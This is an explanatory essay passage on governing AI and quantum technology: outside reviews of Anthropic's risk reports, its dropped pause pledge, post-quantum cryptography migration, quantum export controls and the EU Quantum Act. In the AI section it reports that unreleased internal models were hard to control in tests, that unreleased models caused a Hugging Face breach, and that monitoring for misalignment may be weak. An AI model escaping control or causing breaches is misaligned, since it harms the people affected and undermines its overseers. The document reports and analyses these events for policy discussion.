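Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out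 of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but limited capabilities justify confidence only until a more capable model arrives. Someone then has to show that the new model's capabilities are limited too, using tests that are starting to become too easy for models.

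In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on the dangers of automated research, but found the evidence inadequate. In November, with much better access to internal data, it reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's August report. In this *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. An early-warning threshold is useful only if people recognise when a model has crossed it, and here two well-informed groups could not agree on whether one had.

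Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. Updating a threshold can be an improvement, especially if the old one was vague, but it makes successive reports harder for outsiders to compare.

METR got better access, but the public did not learn more as a result. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. In November it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the removal means readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

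Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and has close social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties and says that it shares an office building with some companies' staff. Its published reviews criticise Anthropic's methods in plain terms, which is better evidence of independence than Gyges allows. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a report is inadequate but cannot make Anthropic write a better one or delay a model until it has done so.

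### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses and relies on a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

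Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) adds that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. One board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

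The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments should be taken seriously. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. They also asked why any competitor should accept a limit that Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, had found too burdensome.

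Anthropic is probably right that stopping on its own would not have made its rivals stop. But the pledge also told everyone in advance what would make the company stop. Such a promise is most valuable when keeping it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew it before that could happen in public. The company was also responding to evidence about its competitors, not to a finding that powerful models were safer than it had feared. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties had the same weakness.

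Later events weaken the argument that a single company cannot slow down. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August without waiting for anyone else. By September, both it and Anthropic had reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety, according to Cotra. These slowdowns were limited, and an indefinite halt would have required a far greater sacrifice. But they suggest that Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment, such as a pause of fixed length while outsiders examined the evidence.

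### Models that stay inside the company

Safety testing has traditionally been done mostly just before release. This made sense when the danger came mainly from how customers used the models, but companies now use their strongest models internally for months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies, whether or not a release was due.

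In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

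OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Still, Anthropic concedes the most important point in its reply. A threshold that applies only at release would let a company use a dangerous model every day without releasing it. The models responsible for the Hugging Face breach, for example, were unreleased.

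The law gives the public little insight into such models. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, on another reasonable schedule they choose. A digest of the bill for the California Legislature states that these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. If the employees are right, outsiders would not know whether the office was told months ago or is still waiting to be told.

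### Rules that can change overnight

This system adapts much faster than legislation does. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months. Developers also see the evidence first and can respond to a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. A legislature writing thresholds in 2023 would have had to guess which abilities would matter and how to test for them. Companies experimented instead, and according to GovAI, their frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

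Companies can loosen their own rules as quickly as they can tighten them. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. A company that expects to miss one of its own requirements can therefore remove the requirement first and avoid a violation.

A company can also choose which of its promises can be enforced. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write, alongside its main policy, a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both this document and the February changes as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange and also discusses a draft bill that Anthropic shared with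 Congress. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for safety. It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and it puts strict biological safeguards on its models. He thinks a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Other developers and several legislatures did take up the idea of a safety framework, which supports the first claim. The second claim creates a conflict of interest. If safety requires staying at the frontier, every proposal to slow down looks like a threat to both safety and revenue, and the people who weigh those two interests also set the pace of development.

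In September, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Embedded evaluators could see problems in training long before a release. But bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas evaluators such as METR are there by agreement with the company.

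A legislature could supply some of that authority without setting any thresholds itself. It could give evaluators a right of access and require independent approval before a company loosens a threshold that a model in development might cross. Companies could still tighten their rules immediately. The approving body would struggle with the lack of settled methods that Cotra describes, but a company would at least have to persuade an outsider before loosening a threshold.

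## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

AI companies often learn what a model can do only after training it. By contrast, researchers knew in advance that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption in everyday use, and by December 2026 nobody had announced such a machine. Governments and companies have used the time to prepare post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist quantum ones.

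### How a quantum computer would find a private key

Public-key encryption gives each user two keys. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. In RSA, one of the two main kinds in use, the public key contains a number N, the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them when N is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

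Peter Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and write down the remainders. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4.
3. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 7² = 49.
4. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5.

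This works because 48 × 50 equals 7⁴ − 1, which is a multiple of 15. Some starting numbers don't produce the factors, in which case one tries another.

Finding the period is the only hard step. For a 2,048-bit N, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so an ordinary computer would never reach the first repeat. A quantum computer puts its qubits into a combination of a vast number of exponents and calculates all their remainders together. It then applies an operation that makes the weights cancel except at values that reveal the period. It measures one of these values, and an ordinary computer does the remaining arithmetic.

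Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main kind, relies on a different mathematical problem, but Shor's method also works on that problem, as *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) explains. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key, are much less vulnerable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still approves those with at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by its researcher Regenscheid (2026), although Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, expected quantum computers to weaken such ciphers significantly.

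### Why a recording made today could matter

When a browser connects to a bank, they first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret session key, a step called key establishment. They then use this key to encrypt everything else with a cipher such as AES. A spy who taps the line can't read the traffic but can store it, including the opening exchange. Years later, the spy could use a quantum computer to work out the session key from that exchange and decrypt the rest, even if the bank has since upgraded its encryption.

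Modern connections normally create fresh keys each time, so a spy would need to run a quantum computer separately for each connection. Early quantum computers will be scarce and expensive, so their owners would presumably start with diplomatic or military traffic rather than online purchases.

Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which show, for example, that a software update came from its maker. It is usually enough to replace signatures shortly before a quantum computer capable of forging them exists, but key establishment has to be replaced earlier.

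### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cofounder of the Institute for Quantum Computing in Canada, expressed the timing problem as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration to new encryption will take, and z is the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption. If x plus y exceeds z, somebody will be able to read some of the data while it is still sensitive.

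Suppose an agency's files must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 7, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. The agency sends its last file under the old encryption in year 7. That file must stay secret until year 17, so it is exposed for five years. Files sent under the old encryption after year 2 are also at risk, though earlier files are exposed for less time.

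| Machine arrives in | Longest exposure (10 + 7 − z) | Traffic at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 5 years | From year 2 to year 7 |
| 8 years | 9 years | From two years ago to year 7 |
| 5 years | 12 years | From five years ago to year 7 |

If a quantum computer able to break the encryption arrives in eight years, even migrating overnight would be too late to protect some files, because a spy could already have copied them. If it arrives in five years, the computer's owner could also read new messages as they arrived and forge signatures for the two years before the agency finishes migrating.

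Real migrations may take longer than seven years. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Estimates of the machine's arrival vary even more. In *Quantum Computing* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites experts who expect it within 10 to 20 years. Microsoft and other companies have warned that it could come within five, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). If migration takes ten years and the machine arrives in five, the inequality holds even for data that needs to stay secret for less than a day.

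The inequality therefore still requires a prediction, but a rough one is often enough. Mosca once estimated a 1-in-7 chance that quantum computers would defeat 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Quantum Computers to Soon Threaten the Web's Security*. No known machine has done so, which was the more likely outcome by his estimate. But a 1-in-7 chance of exposing a government's secrets was still a good reason to start work on a replacement.

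### How NIST chose the replacements

NIST invited proposals in December 2016. *NoMod* (2025), a paper on attacking one of the resulting algorithms, describes the process as combining broad public participation, sustained attempts to break the candidates, and NIST's own evaluation. Designers published their schemes in full, and rivals had a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
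| December 2017 | 69 candidates enter the first round |
| January 2019 | 26 go on to the second |
| July 2020 | Seven finalists and eight alternates remain |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four algorithms and keeps four others for further study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST picks a fifth algorithm, HQC, as a backup for key establishment |
| May 2026 | Nine candidates in a separate contest for more signature schemes reach its third round |

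Two of the candidates failed badly in 2022. Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures. In February, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend. On 5 July, NIST kept SIKE, a scheme for key establishment, as one of four candidates for further study. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

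These attacks needed no quantum computer, so anyone who had rushed to replace RSA with SIKE would have swapped a scheme that a future machine might break for one that a laptop could already break. Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. They combined it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have to break both, and the later attack on SIKE therefore did not expose those connections.

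Open competition thus prevented two bad standards, but Rainbow and SIKE had each been under public scrutiny for more than four years before they were broken, so one of the winners could also have an undiscovered flaw. NIST reduced this risk by choosing algorithms with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2024) released three standards on 13 August that year. ML-KEM, for key establishment, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, a slower signature scheme, relies only on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. HQC relies on error-correcting codes.

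NIST continued evaluating algorithms after publishing its first standards. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists a March 2025 report on the fourth round of the main process and a May 2026 report on the second round of the contest for extra signature algorithms. NIST can add an algorithm without withdrawing the others, so it did not have to wait for a perfect set before publishing the first three.

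### What AI has found so far

The extra signature contest had another upset in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found a much faster attack on HAWK, one of the nine remaining candidates. Other researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack easier, but they did not know whether an attacker could find one. Mythos found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the person directing the model was not a specialist in lattices.

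The expected work to recover a key for the small version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is only a practice target for researchers (The Hacker News, 2026). The two versions proposed for use are larger and still impractical to attack. But they would need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

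The attack exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK, so it does not work against ML-KEM or ML-DSA, although they also use lattices. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously.

Anthropic also reported a faster attack on AES, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which nobody could arrange. Neither result is a reason to delay adopting the new standards.

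But the HAWK result weakens the argument that an algorithm is safe because experts have failed to break it for years. A government agency could run the same kind of search against ML-KEM and keep the result secret. NIST could respond by making large AI searches a regular part of each round. Flaws in the code are probably a more immediate worry than flaws in the mathematics. Anthropic had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and a migration puts a great deal of new code into service.

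### The machine keeps getting smaller on paper

While NIST was testing replacements, other researchers were calculating how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA. Engineers combine many error-prone physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit, and this error correction accounts for most of the computing resources required. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects to its neighbours and one operation in a thousand fails. Their estimate of qubits multiplied by running time was a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates.

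Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimated number of noisy qubits needed at least 20-fold, with a running time of under a week. The 2019 formulas give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates. Gidney's design needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, which is less than a quarter of the logical qubits but two and a half times as many operations. More compact error correction accounts for the rest of the reduction in noisy qubits.

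Elliptic-curve cryptography looks even easier to break than RSA. Earlier papers had estimated that breaking a 224-bit curve would take at least 1,862 logical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) estimated that about half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the attack's requirements at 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about one-seventieth as many gates as Gidney's attack on RSA, so it would take minutes instead of days.

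| Published | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

A design called Pinnacle would need fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA, but each would have to connect to ten others, and the attack would take nearly a month. According to the March paper, half a million qubits on a simpler grid would be more feasible to build, because researchers have barely simulated the error correction that Pinnacle requires.

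Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA halved about every 17 months, without relying on better hardware. Today's devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. A machine with 3,000 would have to grow almost 170-fold to reach half a million, while keeping its error rate low throughout the calculation. The gap is still large, but it is narrowing as hardware engineers build larger machines and algorithm designers reduce the number of qubits needed.

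Published estimates may soon become a less reliable warning. The elliptic-curve result was published with its circuits kept secret, alongside a zero-knowledge proof that lets others verify that the circuits exist without seeing them. Other researchers openly published a comparable design in June, so secrecy kept such a design from the public for about three months. If researchers start withholding the estimates as well, regulators outside the secret services will have little to watch except hardware.

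### Whether the deadlines moved

The United States has brought its post-quantum deadlines forward by four to five years, at least for the most sensitive systems (The Hacker News, 2026). A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed to complete the federal migration by 2035. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gives agencies until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum key establishment in their most valuable and highest-impact systems, and until the end of 2031 to use post-quantum signatures (Federal Register, 2026). National security systems follow a separate timetable.

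NIST kept 2035 as the final date for everything else. Under its draft timetable of November 2024, RSA and elliptic curves would become "deprecated" (usable at the user's own risk) after 2030 and "disallowed" after 2035. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October with the same two dates. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it deprecates all approved key sizes after 2030, whereas the draft deprecated only the weaker ones.

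| | First steps | Most sensitive systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, order to federal agencies | Migration plans by October 2026 | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| Britain, guidance of March 2025 | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union, roadmap of June 2025 | National plans and first measures by the end of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |

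The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre and the European ones from a group of national cybersecurity authorities. Both are recommendations, so a company does not break the law merely by missing them. In the United States, the executive order requires officials to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule that would also apply the 2030 deadline to many government contractors.

The order came 13 months after Gidney's paper and three months after the elliptic-curve estimate, which suggests that the falling estimates mattered. But it cites neither, and the reason it gives is the risk that adversaries are already collecting data, which officials had known about for years. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set an even earlier target of 2029. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows 24 jurisdictions and also finds that regulators keep choosing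 earlier dates.

Neither the order nor the White House's instructions for carrying it out contains a trigger that would move the deadline again if estimates fell further. Officials could add one, for instance by requiring a review whenever a credible design needs fewer than 100,000 qubits. The review would force them to explain why the old date was still safe. It would not speed up the work, and NIST already says that the current deadlines "leave little margin".

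### How far the migration has got

Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the web traffic it handles from human users already used post-quantum key establishment. Most of those users did nothing to get it, because a few companies control the popular browsers and large web services and could update both ends of the connection.

Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found signatures lagging behind the new key exchange, which was shipping in products. One obstacle is the size of the new signatures. Regenscheid's slides list a signature of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, against 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key, and a secure connection usually carries several signatures. Website owners also depend on other organisations to issue the new certificates and on devices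 to recognise them.

US agencies have struggled even with the preparations. None of the 24 that GAO checked had fully addressed all three preparatory practices, which included listing where they use vulnerable cryptography and estimating the cost of replacing it. GAO blamed a lack of cryptographic expertise, procedures for making inventories and finding money, and plans for testing. It made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. The findings come from a confidential September 2025 report, so the agencies may have improved since then, but they had also had the criticism for nine months when the president shortened their deadline.

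The executive order does not settle where the money will come from. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and without funds they could complete their inventories but leave their systems unchanged despite the deadline.

### Making algorithms easy to swap

A flaw in ML-KEM would force everyone using it to migrate again. NIST (2025) therefore promotes crypto agility, the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure without interrupting operations or losing security. NIST published a white paper on the subject by Barker, Chen and colleagues in December 2025 and updated it in June 2026.

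The White House instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), explain how to build systems this way. Programmers should put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the software. They should use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins. Systems that store keys must handle several kinds of keys. When two computers connect, they should be able to agree on an algorithm they both support, but they must refuse obsolete ones, or an attacker could trick them into choosing a weak one.

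During the changeover, agencies can also combine an old algorithm with a new one. A browser and server, for example, run both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, then mix the results into one session key. An attacker has to break both, which protected the connections in the SIKE trial. Vought calls the method an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" because it needs more computing and gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

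This comes close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible technology, because it makes the equipment as well as the rules easier to change. In principle, administrators could stop using a broken algorithm within days of a regulator withdrawing approval.

Some old equipment cannot switch to the new encryption. A factory controller or satellite may have too little memory for the longer keys, and some chips permanently store the key they use to check their own updates. Such a chip will reject an update signed any other way, so the owner has to replace it. Vought notes that agencies have already identified legacy systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, and tells them to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that cannot support the new algorithms.

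The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains that a company can patch a software bug once someone finds it, but replacing the underlying cryptography after it is broken generally takes years unless a substitute is ready.

Agility also protects only traffic sent after the switch to a new algorithm. If somebody breaks ML-KEM in 2033, administrators can switch to HQC for new traffic, but anyone who recorded the old traffic could then decrypt it.

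### Why governments could start early

Shor's proof gave officials the early evidence of harm that they usually lack. In Parson's terms, the mechanism was also familiar, since governments knew what happens when an enemy reads their messages. The only major unknown was when quantum computers would be able to break the encryption.

Post-quantum cryptography also had few opponents, because it placed no restrictions on companies that build quantum computers, and software firms could sell the upgrades. NIST needed no new powers over the quantum industry, because it was already setting the encryption standards that federal agencies must follow and that many companies adopt voluntarily. Cryptographers could test the new algorithms on existing computers, years before a quantum computer could break the old ones.

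The 2016 start was early relative to quantum computers, but public-key encryption was already deeply entrenched, so replacing it may take 10 to 20 years. When Shor published his algorithm in 1994, companies were only beginning to encrypt web traffic, and making the encryption algorithms swappable from the outset would have been much cheaper.

Researchers recognized the threat almost immediately after Shor's discovery, but NIST took 22 years to ask for proposals and nearly eight more to publish standards. The US deadline for replacing digital signatures on the most sensitive systems falls 37 years after the discovery. This delay has been tolerable so far only because quantum hardware has developed slowly.

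## Rules for quantum technology before it is in wide use

Governments have known since 1994 that a quantum computer could break encryption, but they know much less about what else quantum technology will do. Besides computers, the field includes sensors that detect tiny changes in gravity or magnetic fields, and communication links that carry information in the states of single particles. Few people depend on any of these yet, so officials are in the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when rules are easy to make but hard to justify because the technology's effects are still unclear. So far they have mostly controlled who may buy the machines and helped domestic companies build them.

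### Export controls on quantum computers

On 6 September 2024 the US Commerce Department put quantum computers on the list of goods that need an export licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the rule relies on the number of physical qubits that are working, connected and fully controllable, and on the average error rate of the C-NOT gate, an operation that flips one qubit only if another is in the state 1.

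The Bureau wanted both measurements because a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits. A larger machine can also tolerate more errors, since it has more qubits available for correcting them, so the error limit loosens as the number of qubits rises. Nguyen (2025), in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, sets out the full scale, which ten other governments had adopted in virtually identical form by October 2024:

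| Physical qubits | Needs a licence if the C-NOT error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100–199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200–349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350–499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500–699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700–1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A 150-qubit machine therefore needs a licence if it makes one error in every 1,000 C-NOT operations, but not if it makes two.

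The Bureau justified its 34-qubit threshold by saying that 34 good qubits represent "a high level of technological sophistication". It was trying to control the skill that leads to later machines. A 34-qubit machine is not itself dangerous. Describing its state takes 2³⁴ weights, or about 17 billion, which fit into roughly 275 gigabytes of memory, so a large ordinary server can simulate it. According to the March 2026 estimate, an attack on elliptic-curve encryption would need about half a million physical qubits, almost 15,000 times as many.

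For the same reason, the rule covers parts and materials. These include cooling systems that can remove at least 600 milliwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than two days, chips that work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, and silicon with an unusually pure mix of isotopes. These controls may matter more than the ones on complete machines, because a laboratory that builds its own computer still has to buy a cooling system. But the Bureau concedes that no clear line separates cooling systems for basic research from those for large computers.

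Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies. The Bureau presumes approval for partner countries and denial for countries of concern such as China and Russia. It also created an exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls, which gives them a reason to copy the American thresholds.

US law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The Bureau thought requiring licences for researchers from countries of concern would be "devastating" to the field, since more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States go to temporary residents. It therefore let employers keep hiring these researchers, provided the employers report every year who has access to the technology and report departures within 30 days. The Bureau can still require a licence for anyone whose case looks worrying.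 This is closer to real-time governance than the thresholds are, because officials collect information regularly and can act on it without rewriting the rule.

The Bureau put the rule into force on the day of publication and asked for comments afterwards. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency took more than eight years to issue a compulsory rule on nanomaterials after evidence that voluntary reporting had failed. Both agencies were uncertain about the risks, but Congress had given the Bureau the power, under US export law, to act first and justify the details later.

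### How the thresholds have aged

Many governments would control a 2,000-qubit computer, though the largest processor, IBM's Condor, had 1,121 qubits. Nguyen argues that visions of what quantum computers might do inspired these controls more than the state of the hardware did. On this view, the controls serve partly to advertise national ambition, but in practice they restrict the exchange of knowledge, people and equipment between laboratories.

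This explains some of the enthusiasm, but 2,000 qubits is only the top of the scale. A machine with 34 very good qubits or 100 fairly good ones also needs a licence, and the Bureau expected machines at the lower end soon. The controls on parts covered things laboratories were already buying. In May 2024 the United States had also put 37 Chinese quantum companies and institutes on a trade blacklist for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods.

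The hardware has since moved closer to the thresholds. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and a published two-qubit error rate of about 8 in 10,000. The rule covers machines of that size only if their error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, so by these figures the complete machine does not need a licence. At 100 qubits the limit rises to 1 in 1,000, so Helios would need a licence if it had two more qubits and the same error rate, even though the extra qubits would make very little difference to what it can do. A machine's total qubit count can also mislead, because the rule includes only qubits that operators can fully control and connect.

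Thresholds based on physical qubits will also become outdated as error correction improves, because a machine will be able to do more with the same number of physical qubits, much as better algorithms let AI developers do more with the same computing power. The Bureau can change the American thresholds without going to Congress. But its exception depends on other countries having equivalent controls, so if it changes the thresholds alone, the controls will no longer match and trade between allies will become harder. Coordination makes the controls more effective but probably slower to revise.

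The allies chose to coordinate outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for controls on technology with military uses. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) refers instead to "broad technical agreement" among partners. Of the eleven countries, Spain acted first, in May 2023, and the Netherlands last, in October 2024. The EU added quantum computers to its common control list in late 2025.

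There is little public evidence about what the controls have achieved. The Bureau expected about 800 extra submissions from its whole 2024 package, which also covered chipmaking and 3D printing, but that estimate does not show whether the controls slowed any foreign programme. There is also little evidence about the burden on exporters. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the European industry group QuIC wants faster licensing, including easier exports to South Korea, but that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. Governments could provide this data by publishing their processing times.

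### The EU Quantum Act

The European Commission announced in January 2025 that it would propose a quantum act, and planned to do so in the second quarter of 2026. In September, Tar (2026), in *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*, quoted an official who thought the proposal might slip into 2027. The Commission published it on 25 November 2026. It was still a proposal at the start of December, and both the Parliament and the Council must approve it (Xinhua, *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry*, 2026).

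The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* describes three pillars: research, bringing the technology into use, and the security of systems and supplies. A single framework would coordinate national and EU programmes. According to Stanciuc's *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (2026), the body that runs Europe's public supercomputers would manage it and fund contests to solve engineering problems. Every member state would get at least one centre to help companies develop products, and projects close to the market could get easier access to EU funding.

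The 94-page text sets aside no money for research or companies and leaves that to the EU's next long-term budget, so it is not quite a funding law. Europe's shortfall is mostly in private investment. Stanciuc reports that European governments have announced €8.6 billion in quantum funding, compared with €5.3 billion in the United States, but European start-ups raised only €1.1 billion in 2025, compared with about €7 billion for American ones.

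The strictest rule would allow public bodies to buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, or from partners in countries with which the EU has an agreement. European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would not qualify, and the rule would also apply to subcontractors. The proposal also provides for identifying critical suppliers and coordinating the move to post-quantum cryptography.

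*Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, notes that the proposal, unlike the AI Act, largely lacks rules on standards, safety or banned practices. Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at Innsbruck, welcomes the proposal but thinks it treats quantum technology mainly as a matter of industry and security. He would have included ethical principles now, while developers can still build them in, and says Europe only partly managed to do this with social media and AI.

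The choice of legal basis suggests the same. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing from shortly before publication, lists the treaty articles the Commission was working from, all of which concern industrial or research policy. The industrial policy article does not allow the EU to harmonise national laws, so by itself it could not support a law like the AI Act.

The Commission can reasonably reply that most uses of quantum computers are still hypothetical, and that a list of high-risk uses written in 2026 might fit the eventual products as badly as the first draft of the AI Act fitted ChatGPT. But the proposal would speed up investment, build shared infrastructure and create a group of protected suppliers, all of which add to entrenchment. It would be sensible to put a little of that effort into learning about the technology's effects.

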